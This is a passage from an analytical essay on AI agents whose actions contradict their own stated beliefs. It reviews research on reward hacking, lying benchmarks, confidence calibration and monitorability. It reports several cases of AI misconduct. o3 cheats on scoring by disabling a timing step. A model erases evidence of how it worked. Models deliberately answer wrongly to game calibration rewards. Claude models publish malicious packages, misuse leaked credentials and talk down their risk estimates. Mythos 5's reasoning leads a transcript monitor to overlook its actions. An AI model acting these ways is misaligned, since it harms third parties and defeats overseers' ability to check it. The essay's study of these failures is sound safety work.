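| Telling agents to take a firm stance makes like-minded pairs agree more and opposed pairs agree less | 1 of 9 |
| Pairs that share a dislike agree as much as pairs that share a liking | 0 of 9 |
| Pairs with the same opinion agree equally on every topic | 0 of 9 |
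| Among the most opposed pairs, the least open agree least | 1 of 9 |

Most of the models showed the first two patterns, which are broad trends. With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs with opposite ones. But pairs that strongly disliked something averaged only 2.6, while pairs that strongly liked it averaged 4.8. An overseer who had checked only the overall trend would have trusted the survey and been wrong about many individual pairs. Similarly, an agent might delete fewer files as the risk it reports rises, yet ignore that risk whenever a file is in a folder called "old".

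The failures are less conclusive than the table suggests. The expected patterns come from theories about people, so an agent that breaks one may simply be unlike a person, without acting against anything it believes. Some of the tests are also very strict. The one about topics fails a model for any detectable difference, which could be trivial if there were enough conversations. (For Gemma it was as much as 0.71 points, which isn't trivial.)

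### Reading the reasoning

Suppose an agent writes that a file has a 30% chance of being the only copy, that keeping it is the better choice given the payoffs, and that the agent will leave the file alone and move on. It then issues the delete command. Someone who reads only the reasoning will expect the agent to keep the file, but anyone who compares the reasoning with the command can see the mismatch. A program could hold the command until someone has made that comparison. A knowing-doing gap is therefore one of the easier failures to catch, provided the agent writes down what it knows.

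By contrast, if the agent wrote only "old file, safe to remove" when a probe would decode a risk of 30%, an overseer reading the text would see no sign of that risk.

A model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing more often when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues to reach an answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. Deleting a file takes little reasoning, so this result is less reassuring about the disk-space agent.

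METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a trial with OpenAI in which METR used an automated classifier to look for cheating in o3's reasoning across 2,752 past queries. METR read the 15 queries that scored highest and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. METR received only ten of the remaining queries, chosen at random, which is too few to show how much the classifier missed. Even if none of the ten had involved cheating, the true rate among the remaining queries could have been as high as 26%.

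These results are from 2025. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Judging whether the agent knew

After the deletion, the user learns there was no other copy and wants to know whether the agent knew the risk. The user can see the command and the loss, and the log may contain the agent's report of 30%. Because of the mismatch, the user can't tell which estimate led to the deletion, and so can't tell whether a better search for backups would have prevented it.

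The same uncertainty affects tests of lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. By this definition, a model can't lie about a subject if it has no beliefs about it, so the test must first establish what the model believes.

The researchers ask the model a question in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count an answer that contradicts it under pressure as a lie. Across about 1,500 examples, lying rates for the ten models listed ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2,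 both now old.

But the belief a model states when asked neutrally may not be the one that guides its actions. Suppose we ask the disk-space agent in the test about a backup, and can also infer from its other decisions what it acts on. For example, it might quietly copy a file elsewhere before deleting it, which makes little sense if it believes a backup exists.

| Answer when asked neutrally | What it tells the user | What its actions imply | MASK verdict | Verdict going by its actions |
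|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | There is a backup | There is a backup | Lie | Sincere |
| There is a backup | There is a backup | No backup | Honest | Lie |

In the first case, the test flags the agent as lying to the user because its neutral answer differs from the others. In the second, the agent passes because it misleads everyone in the same way.

Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies agreed with the test's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases, which makes it less likely that the test misread its earlier answers. This doesn't show that the elicited belief guides action, because the replies are also just what the model says when asked. The problem is probably smaller for the best recent models, whose written estimates predicted most of their decisions in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, though nobody put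 those models under pressure to lie.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also notes that one of MASK's six types of prompt supplies the relevant facts and includes no questions to elicit the model's belief. For these prompts, the test relies on the assumption that the model has taken in what it read.

The headline score favors incoherent models because it doesn't count a lie when a model's neutral answers conflict. If one model has a consistent belief in half the examples and lies in 60% of those, its lying rate is 30%. If another has a consistent belief in 90% of the examples and lies in half of those, its rate is 45%, although it lies less often when it has a belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues also calculate a version that excludes examples without a consistent belief, which is fairer for comparing models.

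### Cheating that a model disowns

In 2025, METR reported that o3 sometimes engaged in reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning that it exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The model did this even though it seemed able to recognize that it shouldn't. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, disabled a step needed to time the program properly, and returned that answer.

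METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

METR also varied the instructions on another task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. METR adds that the scenario was still somewhat contrived and o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

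o3's cheating may not be a mismatch between belief and action. If its goal was a high score, cheating was a sensible way to get one, even if o3 knew the user wanted something else. METR attributes the cheating to the model's goals, not to a failure to understand the task. An overseer needs to know which explanation is right, because the remedies may differ. A reminder might help an agent that failed to act on what it knew, but o3 already knew what the user wanted and may have had a different goal.

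The ten answers also came after the plan, so o3 may have considered the user's wishes only when asked.

### Checking what the agent does instead

Critics of premise 5 can reply that an overseer doesn't need to know what an agent believes. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For the disk-space agent, a short program could block every delete command until it found an identical file elsewhere. The program would save the file whether the agent had a false belief, ignored a true one or was lying.

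A second language model now commonly does this kind of checking, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The second model reviews the agent's actions, reasoning or both, and can block a step before it does harm.

METR caught most of its examples of cheating without asking the models anything. On tasks with open-ended scores, it looked for suspiciously high scores and read those runs. On tasks with capped scores, it had another model read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs for a person to review. When METR tried both methods on the same runs by an older Claude model, checking high scores found three cases of cheating and the monitoring model found four. Both methods found two of the same cases, so together they found five. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which suggests that they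 missed only one. But subtle cheating could escape both methods, and METR thinks its counts may be far too low.

An agent's reports can help the overseer decide what to check, even if the agent ignores them. Suppose an agent plans to delete 200 files. It gives 180 of them a 2% chance of being the only copy and the other 20 a 30% chance, and these estimates are well calibrated. About ten of the files will be only copies. If the user has time to check just 20 files, checking the ones rated at 30% will save about six of the only copies, while checking 20 at random will save about one. In this case, the mismatch between the agent's estimates and its plan is a useful warning. Premise 5 is therefore most convincing where overseers rely on an agent's reports instead of looking at its actions, or where the reports are poor.

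An overseer has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it, which requires knowing in advance which actions are dangerous. A delete command is easy to recognise, but an agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it or by running a script that empties a folder. If the overseer must approve every command that could destroy a file, the agent saves much less time.

Agents can also interfere with the evidence. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR study in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its conclusion. The METR researchers did not yet see this as cause for alarm.

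Some outcomes are also too hard for people to judge. METR found that telling a clever solution from a cheat can take specialist knowledge and a careful reading of the code, and it expects this to get harder as models improve. For example, an agent might merge two versions of a research dataset to save space, then delete the originals. The merged file would open normally, but the user might need months of work to discover that the merge had dropped something important. Until then, the user's best option might be to ask the agent how confident it was that the merge was correct. The answer would help only if it reflected the estimate the agent had acted on.

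## How far the mismatch can be corrected

Premise 6 states that mismatches are not easily corrected. Critics reply that they are, but "easily corrected" combines four claims. For the agent that reports a 30% risk and deletes the file anyway, they are:

- someone can detect that the deletion contradicts the report
- someone can trace the fault to the agent's estimate or to the step from estimate to action
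- a change to the agent or its surroundings stops such deletions
- the change still works on other disks and other kinds of task

None of the remedies that researchers have tried clearly does all four.

| Remedy | Detects the mismatch | Traces it | Repairs it | Works in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about confidence | If the model states a number | No | Sometimes | Varies by task |
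| Activation steering | No | Partly | On some questions | Untested |
| Writing a decoded belief into the prompt | Yes, with a probe | To the action | Changes actions, but not payoffs | No reliable gain in three games |
| External check | Yes | No | Yes, if its inputs are right | Only with known payoffs and options |
| Repeated answering | Only drifting beliefs | To the belief | Steadies beliefs only | Yes, on other quiz questions |
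| Reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning | No | No | Partly | Same kinds of game only |
| Separate models for belief and action | Makes beliefs visible | Partly | Raises task success | In some games |

### Splitting a loss between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues offer a way to trace the fault. They compare the agent with one that knows the truth, then divide the expected loss into a part due to uncertainty and a part due to acting against its own estimate. Deleting the file is the right choice if another copy exists. If none does, deletion leaves the agent 9 units worse off than keeping the file. At a 30% risk, the expected loss is

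0.3 × 9 = 2.7 units

Keeping the file is the best choice at 30%, but it would still lose 0.7 units on average, because there is a 70% chance that the agent would needlessly forgo 1 unit. The remaining 2 units are the belief-action gap. The agent could avoid losing those 2 units by following its own estimate, but it would need better information to avoid losing the other 0.7.

The researchers applied this method to 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b in the grid maze. They decoded the model's beliefs with probes and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. When the model had to move without reasoning, the gap made up 0.467 of a total loss of 0.681. After reasoning, it made up 0.268 of 0.582. Reasoning cut the gap by 43%, even though the decoded belief became less precise. In positions that the probe hadn't seen in training, it identified the agent's exact location 13% of the time after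 reasoning, down from 35% before.

The true improvement may be smaller, because a poor estimate of a model's values can make its moves look more inconsistent than they are. The researchers inferred the model's values separately before and after reasoning, and the values inferred before reasoning predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning to ask which move it favoured and what it believed about the maze. The model changed its favoured move 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its six answers about the maze switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed right, so the fault in those cases probably lay in the choice of move.

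The model typically settled on its final move about halfway through its reasoning. An agent that has to state its risk estimate before acting should state it early, because it may already have chosen its move by the end of its reasoning.

### Telling a model to use its confidence

Pal and colleagues repeated their answer-defence test on three open models with an extra line in the prompt. One version of the line told the model to stick to beliefs it was confident in and be flexible about the others. Another told it to state its confidence at the end of its answer, before the challenge. A third asked only for a short answer without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average scores, where 1 means perfect consistency.

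| Added instruction | Llama, sampling | Llama, token | Gemma, sampling | Gemma, token | Mistral, sampling | Mistral, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Hold firm only where confident | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| State confidence | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Answer briefly | 0.66 | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

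The improvement is clear on the sampling measure of confidence, but only Mistral improved much on the token measure. The instruction to give a short answer didn't mention confidence, yet it helped Gemma about as much as the other two instructions did. Most of Gemma's gain came from the GPQA science questions, where its score rose from 0.12 to above 0.9 with each of the three instructions.

Having models state a belief before they bet may not fix the bets, because the betting prompt already told them to form their own estimate.

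More recent models ignored a similar instruction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions that they could answer or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining earned nothing. A model with confidence *c* should answer only if

*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% confident. The same threshold applies in the disk-space example, where deletion makes sense only if the agent is at least 90% sure that another copy exists. But the models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty was 100 and they needed to be 99% confident. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

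Confidence can still influence whether models answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when GPT-4o's confidence rose by 0.1, it became about 12 percentage points less likely to decline to answer. Confidence predicted its choices much better than question difficulty did. Models may use their confidence but apply a cut-off that hardly moves when the stakes change, which would reconcile these results with the earlier ones. The fault would then be in the cut-off, and better confidence estimates wouldn't fix it.

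Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models did adjust their cut-offs to the stakes. They may have tested better models, or declining to answer may be a special case. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a strong tendency to always answer.

### Changing the activations or the text

Pal and colleagues also tried activation steering. For each set of questions, they averaged the model's activations over cases where it had stuck to its answer and over cases where it had given way, then subtracted the second average from the first. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it replied to a challenge. On GPQA, this raised Mistral's score from −0.467 to 0.455 and Llama's from 0.224 to 0.564.

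The direction was calculated from 30% of the examples, but the test used the full set, including that 30%. A new direction was also fitted for each set of questions, so we don't know whether one that works on science questions would work on anything else. The direction represents sticking to an answer regardless of the model's confidence, so it is unclear why it should make a model stick to its answers more often when the model is confident.

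Steering can also fail completely. When Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move, gpt-oss-20b chose that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size.

Changing the text of the model's reasoning worked far better. When the reasoning included an added sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if it had given it at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the favoured move in only 9.6% of cases. But a model that one sentence can redirect this easily will also follow a mistaken sentence.

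Sobotka and colleagues decoded a model's estimate and wrote it into the model's prompt. The models' moves changed a great deal, but their payoffs didn't reliably rise. In the two-move game, the best response to that estimate would have earned more, so the models evidently had trouble turning a belief into a good move even when the prompt stated it.

### A program that compares the numbers

An external program can take over that step. In the disk-space example, the program would require the agent to state a risk before each deletion. It would calculate the 10% threshold from the payoffs and block the command because the stated risk of 30% is higher. The agent could then delete only files that it rated below 10%, whatever threshold it would have used itself.

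Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of rule to their ten models after the models had answered, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. The table shows four of the models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for penalty size.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the program decides |
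|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The program improved all ten models' scores, but every score stayed below zero, the score for declining every question. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, probably because its low confidence led the program to block nearly all of its answers. The models were badly overconfident, and the program relied on the confidence they reported. Similarly, if an agent wrongly estimated a 2% chance that a file was the only copy, the check would let the agent delete it. If a model's overconfidence is consistent, a developer could rescale its reports first, as Kaddour and colleagues did with forecasts of success.

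The program also needs the payoffs. If deleting a file gains 1 unit and losing the only copy means a loss of *L* units, the threshold is 1/*L*, so a loss of 100 units would lower it from 10% to 1%. Users rarely say what a file is worth, and few could do so for thousands of files. The program could apply the 1% threshold to every file as a precaution, but it would then block the deletion of every file that the agent rated at 2%, and nearly all of those would be safe to delete if the ratings were accurate.

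Comparing deletion only with keeping the file also leaves out options that might be better, such as compressing the file, moving it to another disk or asking the user. The program can veto a deletion without evaluating these options, but it can't determine what the agent should do instead. Even in the stock-ordering task, the reference policy needed simulations to choose an order. For an agent repairing a large codebase, nobody could list every possible edit, let alone put a value on each.

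Finally, the stated belief may not be the one the agent uses. The program would allow the deletion if the agent reported 3% but acted on an estimate of 30%, and would block a harmless deletion if the agent reported 30% despite having good evidence for 3%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decision to answer might fit its internal probability better than its stated confidence. In that case, the report is wrong, and the program is enforcing the wrong probability.

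### Steadying the estimate

The stated belief can also go out of use because the estimate drifts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had two small open models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. Repeating an answer provides no new evidence, so a coherent model should satisfy

average belief after *k* more answers = current belief

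The disk-space agent fails this test if it gives a probability of 30% now but would give 45%, on average, after answering the same question five more times. The models' probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They settled sooner if the prompt included a few answers the model had already given separately.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that their early probabilities matched their later ones. They trained the models on commonsense questions, but the drift also decreased for science and general-knowledge questions. This is good evidence that the correction carries over to new material, although that material was all quiz questions.

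A belief can settle without becoming more accurate or better calibrated. On the commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% when it answered repeatedly without the separate answers in its prompt. Including five separate answers restored its accuracy to 78%. Fine-tuning combined with five separate answers reduced calibration error on all three sets of questions, but with only one separate answer, the error on science questions rose from 0.125 to 0.194. The method also doesn't correct actions, so an agent whose estimate settles at 30% can still delete the file.

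### Training agents on their reasoning and beliefs

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, to train Gemma 2 models on their own written reasoning in the bandit problems. After training, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. It also chose its most-pressed button 35% of the time, down from 70%, when the history repeated a button up to ten times. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, separate training raised the average result from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss.

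The models still explored too little. Schmied and colleagues measured the knowing-doing gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained only the two smaller ones, so the gains don't show that training makes a model follow its own correct reasoning more often. Models that learned by imitating the upper-confidence-bound rule played about as well as the rule itself, even in a version with no written reasoning, so a model can evidently learn good actions without stating any belief that those actions could match.

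Rewarding accurate statements of confidence can backfire. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses twice the squared error of its stated confidence. If it has a 30% chance of being right and honestly says so, it can expect

0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 points

It would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero points. With half the penalty, an honest attempt would earn 0.09 points and the incentive to answer wrongly would disappear. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found such gaming in practice. Under two exploitable reward schemes, accuracy fell in all but one case, and models often declined to answer as a way of being wrong on purpose. Schemes without the loophole generally reduced this behaviour. An agent rewarded for freeing disk space under an external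 check could similarly learn to report 9% for every file.

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the action depend on the stated belief by dividing the agent into two models. One lists claims about the situation and labels each on a seven-step scale that includes "confirmed", "probable" and "doubtful". The other chooses the action based on the goal, the latest observation and the list of claims. It doesn't receive the history, so almost all its information about earlier steps comes from the stated beliefs. Reinforcement learning trains both models together.

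The agents were trained only on Quest, a text adventure, but were also tested on two other games. In Treasure, they had to find an object in a maze, and in Cooking, they had to prepare food. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Model and method | Quest | Treasure | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 4.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 |
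| Qwen2.5-3B, Agent-BRACE | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 |

The benefit carried over well to Treasure, which involves similar navigation. It carried over to Cooking for the smaller model, but the larger one did no better there than before training and worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

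The labels seem to matter. When Singh and colleagues trained a version with only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", the larger model's average success fell from 79.3% to 65.3%. But they measured task success, not how often actions matched beliefs. A more direct test would change a label from "probable" to "doubtful" and see whether the next action changed.

The stated beliefs were also not very accurate. Their average squared error on Quest fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over 14 steps, but rating every claim at 50% would have given an error of 0.25. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it treated "unknown" as a probability of zero.

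Few other studies show whether the effects of such training last. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested reinforcement learning for agents on tasks similar to those in training, so its effect in unfamiliar environments is still an open question.

### Whether better models will solve the problem unaided

The mismatch will probably shrink, because beliefs and decisions already agreed more closely in the more capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested.

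A model can get better at estimating its chances of being right without getting better at acting on the estimate. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, allowing DeepSeek V3.2 to reason reduced its calibration error on the hardest questions from 0.74 to 0.47, but the share of its decisions that matched its stated confidence fell from 18% to 12%. Its confidence was lower and more realistic, so it should have declined to answer more often, but it kept answering.

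Consistency can also be high for the wrong reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent of the ten models, at 62%, but scored −0.775. It was so overconfident that answering often looked like the right decision.

Progress on ordinary tests may not help much with this problem. If a test gives zero for a wrong answer and zero for declining, the correct confidence threshold for answering is zero, and a model should always guess. Training a model to score well on such tests doesn't teach it how to change the threshold when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

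More capable agents are also given harder decisions. In the games that Sobotka and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 mini failed to act on its stated beliefs much more often when it had three possible moves than when it had two. An agent repairing a server has many more options than that.

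## Whether the resulting failures are dangerous

According to premise 7, the failures that mismatches cause are serious. A sceptic can accept the earlier premises and still object that a mismatch is only a competence problem. An agent that estimates a 30% risk and deletes the file anyway has done its job badly, and its developer should fix the mismatch like any other bug. On this view, safety research should concentrate on agents that pursue harmful goals.

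But a bug can be dangerous too. Rabanser and colleagues use a classical definition of risk that doesn't mention the cause of a failure:

risk = probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of a mismatch at each decision. In the stock-ordering task, a mismatch might lead it to order 20 units more than its own forecast justifies. Holding the extra units for a week costs $20, after which a smaller order uses up the surplus. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20, or $0.40 per decision. In the disk example, the file might be a dataset that would cost $100,000 to collect again. If the agent's 30% estimate is well calibrated, the expected loss from the same defect is 0.02 × 0.3 × $100,000, or $600, which is 1,500 times as much.

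An average can hide how severe failures are. Rabanser and colleagues weight low-severity violations at 0.25 and high-severity ones at 1, so an agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. They therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint.

The competence objection is right that mismatches aren't special in this respect, since a false belief could destroy the same dataset.

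### Whether inconsistency protects people

Inconsistency might make some agents safer. To copy itself to an outside server without permission, an agent would have to find a way out, open an account and avoid being noticed, all while acting consistently with its beliefs. An agent with an independent 10% chance of acting against its beliefs at each step would complete 20 steps without doing so only about 12% of the time.

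Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, made a broader version of this argument in a 2023 essay. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the "hot mess theory". Many fears about superintelligent AI assume instead that it will pursue a single goal relentlessly.

To test how intelligence relates to coherence, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, living things, people and organisations. Five raters ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explained each entry's behaviour. Among living things, organisations and models alike, the raters judged the more intelligent entries to be less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that AI failures would probably resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

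This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have confused it with simplicity. A sea anemone may seem more coherent than a crow only because we understand more of what it does. Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, later measured error-incoherence directly and concluded that scale alone was unlikely to remove it. That is a weaker claim than the hot mess theory's prediction that incoherence will grow.

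Critics reply that people are inconsistent and still powerful. People break their resolutions and hold contradictory opinions, but they have also built cities and driven other species to extinction. Sohl-Dickstein's own formula allows for this:

effective capability = total capability × share used coherently

If an agent's total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 80% to 40%, its effective capability rises from 8 to 40. Developers also have a commercial reason to raise the coherent share, because customers pay for finished work.

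A powerful system can also be dangerous when it is erratic. An agent in charge of a power grid could cause a blackout with one bad action, without any plan to do so. Inconsistency can also keep an agent from acting on good intentions, as when the disk-space agent deletes a file that, by its own estimate, it should have kept.

The protection also depends on the kind of mismatch. An agent that applies the same wrong cut-off every time is consistent enough to carry out a long plan. Even an erratic agent may be able to try again after a mistake.

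Sohl-Dickstein adds that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, so it is less likely to surprise us. That is plausible for common mismatches but not for rare ones, which tests can easily miss.

### If better models close the gap

Suppose an agent acts against its own beliefs and goals on 40 of the 100 files that the user would want to keep. If the agent shares the user's goals, it wrongly deletes those 40, and making it act consistently would save them. If it cares only about freeing space, it means to delete all 100 but fails to delete those 40, and making it act consistently would cause it to delete them too.

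In both cases the agent would become more predictable to someone who knew its goal. But a user who wrongly assumed that the space-freeing agent shared their goals would expect it to keep all 100 files and would be wrong about every one. Knowing an agent's goals would therefore matter more if agents were more consistent.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Incoherent beliefs carry a different risk, which is that other people can exploit them with a Dutch book. If the disk-space agent treats its conflicting estimates of 30% and 95% as fair prices, a trader can sell it a ticket on each outcome:

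| Ticket | Price | Pays if it is the only copy | Pays if another copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is the only copy" | $30 | $100 | $0 |
| "Another copy exists" | $95 | $0 | $100 |
| Both together | $125 | $100 | $100 |

The agent loses $25 either way. If its two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the trader could profit by buying the tickets from the agent instead.

A single action that contradicts a belief doesn't guarantee a loss. If a model bets at a price of 70% on an event to which it assigns a 60% probability, its expected return is negative, but it still makes money if the event happens. A trader could guarantee a profit if the agent's actions also conflicted with one another. For example, the agent might pay $60 for a ticket described as a bet, then sell the same ticket back for $50 when the trader described it as insurance. Among the models that Smolin and Wilder tested,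 mainly the weaker ones would be vulnerable to this.

Most deployed agents don't take bets, and an agent clearing a disk has nothing to trade. Agents that shop, negotiate or trade are more exposed. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase, bypassing the user's confirmation. A company may also run many copies of an agent in separate conversations, where Filbry and colleagues found the most incoherence. A trader could then buy from one copy and sell to another.

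The company could limit its losses by capping what the agents spend or by giving all the copies a shared record of prices, and it would probably notice if it kept losing money. Exploitation is a real weakness of agents that handle money, but it has little bearing on accidents such as deleting a file.

### Claude models that entered real systems

Incidents outside the laboratory are a harder test of the concept, because nobody designed them to separate beliefs from actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's systems and find hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

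Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It had first reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company and leaked the company's credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database.

Anthropic initially attributed the incidents mainly to Claude's false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September 2026, it published a fuller assessment that also covered a fourth incident. There it withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed, which it had based only on what Claude said it believed. It now identified two problems: biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task.

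The evidence of bias is strong for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

Mythos 5's stated estimate also changed to suit its actions. When Anthropic replayed part of the run and asked for the probability that the target was real third-party infrastructure, the model said 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. When challenged in cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

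The rule used for the disk justifies an action with a 5% risk only if the possible harm is less than 20 times the gain. Publishing malware to win an exercise would surely fail that rule, although the immediate step, as the model wrote, was only to register a throwaway account. The model lowered its estimate without any new evidence, which made the plan look more reasonable. A test that compares reports with actions could miss this kind of failure, because changing the report removes the mismatch.

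Anthropic also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there, to see what changed their behaviour:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a real, long-established business | Actions against the target went from 69% to 67% |
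| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | Actions against the target fell to 23% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real | It stopped in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |

At one point in Mythos 5's run, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replies saying it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time in either case. This resembles a mismatch between belief and action, but saying that the target "might be real" doesn't state how likely that is, and the model may still have thought a simulation much more likely. It may also have given little weight to harming outsiders, which would be a fault in its goals. The most likely explanation is a biased belief combined with too little concern about being wrong.

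Opus 4.7 is a clearer case of a false belief. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its behaviour changed when Anthropic told it clearly that it didn't have permission, so its belief about permission evidently guided its actions. Yet when asked during replays, it gave an average probability of 25% that the company was unrelated to the exercise. Attacking despite that estimate is similar to what the disk-space agent does at 30%.

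The internal research model did act on its belief and stopped attacking once it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic's replays suggest that this was partly luck. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done. The harm therefore fits Sohl-Dickstein's comparison with industrial accidents. The behaviour fits the hot mess theory less well, because the models pursued their tasks persistently for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The problem also wasn't obvious beforehand, since Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

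Biased reasoning can also mislead an overseer. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true, so it is hard to tell how they would behave in a real system.

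The record of these incidents is unusually good because Anthropic had the full transcripts, could rerun the models from any point and could examine their activations. In 19% of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, a tool that translates activations into text found internal signs of "this is real". But the tool's output can include made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

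### The Replit deletion

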